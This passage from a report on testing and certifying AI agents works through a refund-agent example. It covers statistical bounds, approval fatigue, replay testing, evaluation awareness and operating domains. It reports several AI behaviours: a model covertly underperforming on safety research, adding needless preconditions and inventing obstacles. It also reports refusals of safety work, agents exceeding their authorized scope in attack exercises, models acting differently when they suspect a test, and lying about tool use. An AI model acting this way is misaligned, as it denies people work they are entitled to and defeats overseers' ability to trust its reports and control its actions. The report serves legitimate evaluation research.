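### Pass marks and repeated attempts

A pass mark allows some failures, so meeting it supports a weaker claim than passing every test. The Trust Certificate requires a 95% pass rate, which means at least 29 passes on the 30-scenario suites in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot. If an agent passes exactly 29, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 15%.

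The table shows how likely agents of different quality are to reach the 95% mark. These are again original calculations under the same three assumptions, and each attempt uses new scenarios.

| True pass rate | One suite of 30 | At least once in five suites of 30 | One suite of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 97% | 77% | Over 99% | 98% |

An agent whose true pass rate is 90% should fail certification, but with a small test suite, a developer who tries five times will probably get it certified. A small suite also rejects nearly a quarter of agents whose true pass rate is 97%. A suite of 300 scenarios distinguishes the two kinds of agent much more reliably.

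The gate's owner therefore needs to know how many attempts the developers made, including the failed ones. If the rules allow five attempts, the chance of error on each should be 1% instead of 5%. Each attempt then needs about 46,000 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000.

If developers correct the agent between attempts and rerun the scenarios it failed, they learn only whether it can now handle those scenarios, which are no longer a fair sample of the situations it could face. The correction may also have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

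### When an attacker chooses the requests

A failure rate is an average over some mix of requests, and a thief can choose requests that are more likely to fail. Suppose the refund agent mishandles one wording in 10,000. Ordinary customers would trigger a wrong refund every five days, but a thief who finds the wording can use it repeatedly. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

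Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection attacks 10 times each against Claude models in auto mode, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If they were all independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, and the bound is about 4%. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tunes against the current one may succeed more often than either bound.

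Skilled attackers adapt their approach during a campaign. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it involves 100 messages, because each message depends on the reply to the last. One campaign can still provide strong evidence if the attackers are much more likely to break weak agents than strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones, so its failure to break an agent multiplies the odds that the agent is strong by nine. If the team broke 85% of strong agents and still broke 90% of weak ones, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The refund shop could measure how often the team breaks weak agents by giving it a deliberately weakened copy of the shop's agent.

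An attacker can also keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all 10 tries at each. In their analysis, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, but only for a limited number of attempts at individual steps. That limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that no step is ever easier in use than in the test, which the test doesn't check.

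The same reasoning applies to a thief who needs several steps to deceive the refund agent. If each conversation starts fresh, the thief loses all earlier progress after a failed attempt. But if the agent remembers that the customer's identity is confirmed, the thief can continue from there the next day.

### What an approval shows about the reviewer

A signed approval shows that someone accepted a particular request at a particular time, but not whether they read it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to examine some kinds of request much more closely than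 others.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

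People without a software background did better, but not well, in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved about 40% of those seven.

The information on the screen makes a large difference to reviewers' decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so the problem was visible only in the file's history. The last column of the table is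 this report's own calculation of how many approved requests would be unsafe if 1% of all requests were unsafe and reviewers performed as they did in the study.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Unsafe share after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48% |
| Details, user's original limits, full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37% |
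| Same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% |

An approval based on a short description reduces the share of unsafe actions by less than half. The best display reduces it by almost three quarters, although its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did and have less reason to stay alert.

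Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how well they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without visible signs of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks and others found evidence of the defect but misread it, so a log of their activity would have made them look diligent.

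*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

A second reviewer helps only if they catch mistakes the first one misses. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its study, and the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the automated check missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

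The refund shop could measure its reviewers the same way, by adding a few fake requests that they should refuse. Each approval record could then include the percentage of fake requests the reviewer catches, how many requests they had already reviewed that day, and exactly what their screen showed. A policy could accept a $600 refund if the reviewer who approved it catches 80% of fake requests, but send it to a second person if the reviewer catches 15%.

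### Widening permission as evidence accumulates

Graduated schemes start an agent with little authority and add more as evidence comes in. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that run computer networks and cloud services, and propose an "operational assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. The contract specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence it needs, the checks it can't bypass, a budget for its actions, and how to undo them. An agent might begin by reading logs, then propose changes, and eventually make them itself. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes, which can do the most damage.

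*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Approvals are easy to collect, but a gate that treated those clicks as grounds for promotion would give an agent more permission because its user had stopped paying attention.

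Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help either. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. About 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

Results from live use are better evidence, provided someone checks them. The refund agent reaches 30,000 refunds in 15 days, but a customer who receives too much money may not complain, so a refund without a complaint can't be counted as correct. If employees audit 100 randomly chosen refunds a day, checking 30,000 will take 300 days, and the developers will probably have changed the agent by then. Before the limit rises from $50 to $200, the agent also needs tests with refunds between those amounts, including simulated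 attacks, because a higher limit gives attackers more to gain.

### Setting limits by possible loss

The same failure rate can be acceptable for small refunds and ruinous for large ones. A policy can combine the two by limiting the loss that the tests leave possible. The bound of 3/n, multiplied by the number of refunds per day and the refund limit, gives a cautious estimate of the average daily loss. Rearranging it gives the number of trials:

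```
clean trials needed = 3 × refunds per day × refund limit / acceptable daily loss
```

If the shop can accept an average loss of $400 a day, the requirements at 2,000 refunds a day are:

| Refund limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| $20 | 300 |
| $50 | 750 |
| $200 | 3,000 |
| $1,000 | 15,000 |

The 300 existing trials therefore justify a limit of $20, although the developers tested refunds up to $200. The calculation is cautious because it treats every refund as being at the limit and every mistake as a total loss. A shop with mostly small refunds could set a higher limit.

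Kaur uses decision theory to reach a similar rule. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the system is equally likely to be either before testing, the tests should raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe system causes harm in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, this requires 915 trials without harm. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it requires 92,097.

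Both methods depend on a failure rate that an attacker can make irrelevant, but a cap on total losses does not. If the payment system stops unreviewed refunds to new accounts once they total $2,000 in a day, a thief who uses only new accounts can't take more than that before a person reviews the refunds, even with a trick that always works. The cap requires no test record, and it holds even if every assumption behind the 300 trials is wrong.

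Some losses have no obvious upper limit. If the refund agent could export the customer database, a single mistake might expose every customer in it, and the formula would give no sensible number of trials. Anthropic's automated check is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The refund agent doesn't need to export anything, so the shop can leave out the export tool.

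## How well do tests predict what an agent does in use?

Three hundred clean trials put a limit on the refund agent's failure rate only if the scenarios resemble its real work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave afterwards. One reason is that many benchmarks, or standardized tests, don't measure the ability their designers intended, for example because a model can find shortcuts to the right multiple-choice answers. Another is that scores can hold steady while behavior gets worse. In a study cited in the report, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their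 benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Developers also can't anticipate every way a system might fail.

### Where tests and use come apart

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users, permissions, incentives and combinations of components that determine what a system does in use. The refund agent's test differs from its job in most of these respects.

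The scripted customers in a test ask for refunds in ways the developers thought of. A real customer might instead write that someone approved the refund yesterday and ask when it will arrive. Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's behavior. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

The test conversations may also be too short. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps would get through 95% of five-step conversations without a mistake, but only 67% of 40-step ones. Real agents can do better or worse than this, since they sometimes notice a mistake and sometimes build on it.

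The developers tried no attacks, but even a record that lists attacks can be hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is on the attacking team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

Finally, the refund agent may have to deal with other agents. A customer could use an AI agent to try a thousand versions of the same claim. The shop might also have a second agent that looks for fraud, and if it uses the same model as the refund agent, a trick that works on one may well work on the other. Testing the refund agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

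### Replaying real conversations

A developer can narrow the gap by taking test cases from real use. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain. There are five steps:

1. Pick conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
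2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind, using a language model with fixed instructions as the grader. The share of responses that misbehave is the predicted rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the two rates.

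Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden sexual content and lying to users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had changed their software after the model's release.

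They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first used difficult prompts, which were real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumed that each rate would not change from the previous model.

| Question | Compared with | Result for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Will the rate rise or fall? (changes of at least 1.5 times) | Difficult prompts | Right in 92% of cases, against 54% |
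| What will GPT-5.4's rate be? (forbidden content) | Difficult prompts | Closer in 6 of 9 categories |
| What will GPT-5.4's rate be? (all categories) | Assuming no change | Closer in 11 of 20 |
| What will GPT-5.4's rate be? (changes of at least 1.5 times) | Assuming no change | Closer in 8 of 11 |

Overall, replay was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful in cases where the new model behaved differently, which are the cases a gate's owner most needs to know about.

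Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The error factor is more useful than the correlation, because a high correlation is easier to reach when some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. If a replay predicted one wrong refund every five days and the real rate were five times as high, the refund agent would make one every day.

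The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

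The same behavior is also some evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. This check was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behavior.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents because their tools depend on the state of the outside world. The refund agent's payment service may be slow today, and an order may have changed since the original conversation. An untested agent connected to the live service could make the wrong payments that the test is supposed to prevent.

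Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then judged which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

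For the refund agent, a database of past payment calls would probably be the most useful of these, because it would contain the timeouts and error messages that the developers' simulated tool never produced.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates still gave a rough idea of the rates. The refund shop could similarly start with old conversations between customers and its human staff.

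Replaying old conversations is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain no requests for tools that didn't exist yet. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary chats, because the main study left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. Testers therefore still need difficult prompts and deliberate attacks, even though these predict everyday failure rates poorly.

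### Can a model recognize a test?

A test can match real use in every respect the developers thought of and still give misleading results if the model recognizes it as a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, its behavior may not change.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the ability itself. They showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or was meant to measure a model. The score for a transcript is the share of questions that the model answers with "test":

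```
P(eval) = (1/K) × Σ v_k      v_k = 1 for "test", 0 for "real use"
```

Li and colleagues measured each model's performance with AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect judgment would give 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company did better than that company's older ones.

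These figures depend on how the researchers asked and on which real conversations they used. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Every judge tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In a separate experiment with six models, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

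Models are much worse at telling a test from real use when the test is realistic. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code. They reran the tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, where another model played the user and made up the tools' responses. Then they showed models a real and a simulated session and asked which was the test. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance.

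When the same simulation presented opportunities to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell they were being tested, often citing the high stakes and sensitivity of the situation. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between clues in the environment, such as implausible tool responses, and clues in the task. Better simulation removes only the clues in the environment. The refund shop can make an ordinary $140 request look entirely real, but it will have more trouble with a message in which the chief executive demands $50,000 within the hour. An agent that has never seen such a message in its daily work has good reason to suspect a test.

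A third method looks inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each. The average difference between the two gives a direction:

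```
v = (1/16) × Σ (activity for "real user" − activity for "evaluator")
```

They then measured how far the activity for new prompts lay along this direction. In each model, at least one layer separated benchmark questions from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7. The two groups of prompts also differed in topic, style and length, which weakens the evidence that the models represent "this is a test" as such.

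### Noticing without being asked

Nobody asks the refund agent in use whether a customer is real, so researchers mostly search a model's written reasoning to find out whether it considers the question. Heidari and colleagues gave their six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, three times each, and had another model look for signs of test awareness in the responses. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The internal signal also didn't predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, which is about what random directions produced.

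Souly and colleagues found much higher rates in their sabotage scenarios. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test, or the target of a manipulation attempt, in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% without and 36.3% with. The models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what it noticed.

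Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 engaged in "metagaming" in tests and in real use. They use the term to mean reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

| Measure | Real use | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (safety tests only) |
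| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row measures ability, and the other two measure what the model does unprompted. Many of the tests were recognizable from obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The false alarms in real use came mostly from people who were trying out the model or doing homework.

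In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. This is a strong result for replay, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue its predecessor's, and the predecessor's style may reveal the replay. Li and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation. Which model had originally written the conversation still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

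Newer models appear to detect more often that they are being tested. The news outlet Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which led the outside evaluator Apollo Research to doubt the value of its own tests of the model. OpenAI found still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to passages of its safety report quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

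### Does the model then behave differently?

The simplest way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it about the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request followed one of five introductions, which were identical except for an added note. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, compared with no note.

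| Note added to the introduction | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety test, and reviewers will score it | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company keeps logs to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The first note made the models refuse harmful requests more often in all 24 combinations of model and language. Mentioning logs alone had little effect, so the models weren't just reacting to being watched. The models were of moderate size and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Because they had been told about the test, the experiment shows how models act on that information, but not how often they work it out for themselves.

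The Decoder's article *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes another experiment, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

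Other findings point to a smaller effect. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which mentioning a test made little difference to what models did. Heidari and colleagues made three of the four models they studied talk more about tests by shifting the models' internal activity, but they did not measure whether the models behaved any better. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case of sabotage in any of their four models. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, and their scenarios may not have given it that confidence.

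If the refund agent's model is more cautious whenever it suspects a test, its test record will show fewer wrong refunds and more refusals of valid requests than occur in use. The record for version 14 shows no wrong refunds and four refusals of valid requests. That would fit a model that had noticed the test, but it would equally fit one that is just as cautious in use.

### The same task for a different purpose

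Behavior can also depend on what a task seems to be for, whether or not the model suspects a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without telling its users. Staff had noticed the problem first. In their account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused.

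OpenAI then built a test to isolate the effect. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the design in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Each task came in two versions with technically identical code. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

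OpenAI next removed certain runs to see what would close the gap:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those with any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

The last row links the gap to ethical doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it. The model may have expressed them mainly on tasks it would have done badly anyway. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research. A model might reasonably hesitate over many of the tasks, such as training another model to evade monitoring. An open refusal would have been easy to deal with, but a user who receives poor work without warning may conclude that the task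 can't be done.

The effect also appeared in everyday work at OpenAI. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests about capabilities. These figures are probably underestimates, because most of the gap in the test came from runs whose reasoning contained no such decision.

A test record with the entry "coding tasks, research code, PASSED" could be accurate for one version of these tasks and misleading for the other. The refund agent's record has the same weakness because it lists the amounts and the language, but not whether the scenarios presented a payment as an ordinary return, a goodwill gesture or the settlement of a complaint. The agent might handle a $140 payment correctly when it is presented in one of these ways but not in another.

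Two tests of whether AI models stay within their authorized task ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. In OpenAI's own test, which it modeled on a real incident, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In simulated cyberattack exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra went outside its scope and completed an attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The scenarios were different, so both results can be right. But a gate that used only a "stays within scope: PASSED" record from OpenAI's test would have no information about the behavior the Institute found.

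The institute's exercise also identified a practical way to reduce the behavior substantially, which was to tell Astra that anything not on the list was out of scope. Simulations by Souly and colleagues were similarly useful in anticipating refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often declined to help with safety research in the simulations, and Sonnet 4.5 later refused twice during the team's real work, once when a researcher asked it to format the descriptions of the test scenarios.

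### What the test record should add

Some of these problems have fairly cheap remedies. The shop can take scenarios from recent real requests, copy the payment service's actual errors, and present each scenario with several purposes. It can also search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of evaluation awareness alongside the results of safety tests, although theirs comes from questioning the model, not from searching its reasoning. The record for version 14 could then have four more entries, again with invented details:

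```
Scenario source:     written by the developers, none from real requests
Stated purpose:      ordinary returns only
Mentions of a test:  41 of 300 runs (grader could read the reasoning)
Predicted failures:  at most 1 wrong refund in 100
```

A gate can compare the stated purpose with the category that the support platform assigns to each request, and send complaints to a person. The third entry is harder to use. Forty-one mentions are a reason to repeat the test with more realistic scenarios, but a low number wouldn't prove that the model hadn't noticed the test, especially if the grader couldn't see its reasoning. The count can also be too low if it covers only the final version of each conversation. In Souly and colleagues' setup, the model playing the user could rewind when the other model became suspicious and try a different approach.

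The last entry lets the shop check the test's prediction against real refunds. The predicted maximum of 1 in 100 follows statistically from 300 clean trials if the scenarios are representative. If employees audit 3,000 random refunds in the first month and find 90 wrong, the real rate is about three times that maximum. The gate should then lower the agent's limit, even if the record hasn't expired and every hash still matches.

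## Can a gate tell that an agent has left the conditions it was tested in?

A gate could compare each refund request with the tested conditions before the shop pays, whereas an audit finds wrong refunds weeks afterward. The comparison is exact for conditions such as the amount, but the gate has to estimate others, such as what the customer really wants, and current detectors make a lot of mistakes.

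### Operational design domains

Engineers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system may drive. A driverless taxi's domain might be mapped city streets, without snow, at up to 45 miles per hour. If it starts to snow, the evidence for the taxi's safety no longer applies, because it was gathered in other weather. The taxi then hands control to a human driver, if there is one, or enters a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside.

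*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, adapts the idea to agents in banks. The domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Any claim that the agent is reliable no longer applies when it operates outside that domain, and the agent should then halt, refuse or escalate. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money).

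*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, defines the domain more formally as a certified subset of all the states of the world that the agent could meet, described along five dimensions. The last column adapts these dimensions to the refund agent.

| Dimension | Content | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
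| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, dynamics | Payment service and its response times |
| Perceptual | Available sensors, visibility | Whether the order and parcel-tracking systems are reachable |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy, access restrictions | Holiday sales, length of the queue |
| Governance | Authorizations, policy zones | Refund permissions and limits |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | Customer data the agent may read |

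Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Software estimates the current state of the world from sensor data and checks whether it lies in the domain. A clinical procedure is under way in room 15, so the software removes that visit from the plan and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to room 12 is dim but still within the domain if the robot drives slowly. In symbols:

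```
p_O = p_U           if the estimated state is in the domain
p_O = f_ODD(p_U)    otherwise
```

Here p_U is the plan already approved as consistent with the user's request and the rules, p_O is the plan that is allowed to run, and f_ODD cuts a plan back to its valid part. The software also sets how autonomously the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how far it may go before the next checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the software can only tighten these limits. If the agent leaves the domain altogether, the software triggers the minimal risk condition.

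This check is the middle layer of three. Before it, a user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules, and after it, a functional layer watches the plan being carried out. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with some probability, and that guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The probability that the whole run is safe is therefore

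```
P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU
```

In this formula, p_U is the probability that the user layer delivers its guarantee, and the other two factors are the probabilities that each later layer delivers its guarantee, given that the earlier ones delivered theirs. If each factor is 99%, their product is about 97%. Bensalem and colleagues don't know how to estimate these factors reliably for language-model agents, because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones and standard statistical methods assume independent trials. Their architecture is a sketch, and they have not tested it on a working agent.

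A test record can be read as a contract of this kind, with the tested conditions as the assumption and the low failure rate as the guarantee. The agent may still do well outside those conditions, but the record gives no reason to expect it.

Removing steps from a plan can do harm in office work. The robot can skip room 15 and still visit the others, but suppose the refund agent plans to cancel a replacement order and then refund $350. If the gate removes only the refund, the customer gets neither the goods nor the money. A gate should hold the whole plan unless the remaining steps make sense without the removed one.

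### What the gate can read, and what it has to estimate

| | Examples | How the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Model version, tools, permissions, amount, class of data, live or test environment | Compares a field with the test record |
| Estimated | Language, topic, difficulty of the task, customer's intent | Runs a classifier, which makes mistakes |
| Unrecorded | Anything the developers didn't think to write down | Has nothing to compare |

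Exact checks take little computation and are hard to fool, except for the check on a rented model's version, which relies on what the provider reports. But passing all of them doesn't mean that anyone tested a similar case. Suppose refunds vary by five bands of amount, four reasons, three types of account, two payment methods and three delivery statuses. That makes 360 combinations, and the refund agent's developers ran 300 scenarios. A $190 refund to a new account for a lost parcel might be within every tested range even though no scenario combined the three. A stricter policy could count the scenarios that resemble the request and require, say, at least five.

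For the estimated conditions, a developer can't always rely on the agent itself to notice when a request is outside its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 agents, such as a bank assistant and a medical scheduler. Each agent was given exam questions unrelated to its role, first in plain form and then rewritten by another model to look like part of its job. With Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B, the agents answered an average of 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's summary gives 70.72% for the disguised questions, but that is the difference between the two refusal rates.) Some larger commercial models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, while GPT-5 refused 63%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. After a further round of disguise, ChatGPT-5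 and Claude Opus 4 answered a coding question outside their role.

Unrecorded conditions are the hardest to handle because no rule refers to them. In Tuan and Sanyal's example of the Vietnamese bank agent and the stripped accents, a record that listed languages, amounts and tools would not have helped, because nobody had thought of accents as a condition. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping full test transcripts. If someone later suspects that conversation length matters, they can measure it in the old transcripts and add it to the policy without rerunning the tests.

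### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Statistical detectors try to cover conditions that nobody listed. Instead of asking whether a request is dangerous, they measure how much it differs from earlier examples. One common measure, perplexity, is how surprising a language model finds the text. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, uses a model's internal activity x for each conversation:

```
distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))
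```

Here μ is the average of x over known safe conversations, and Σ describes how x usually varies around that average. A deviation counts more in a direction where safe conversations vary little.

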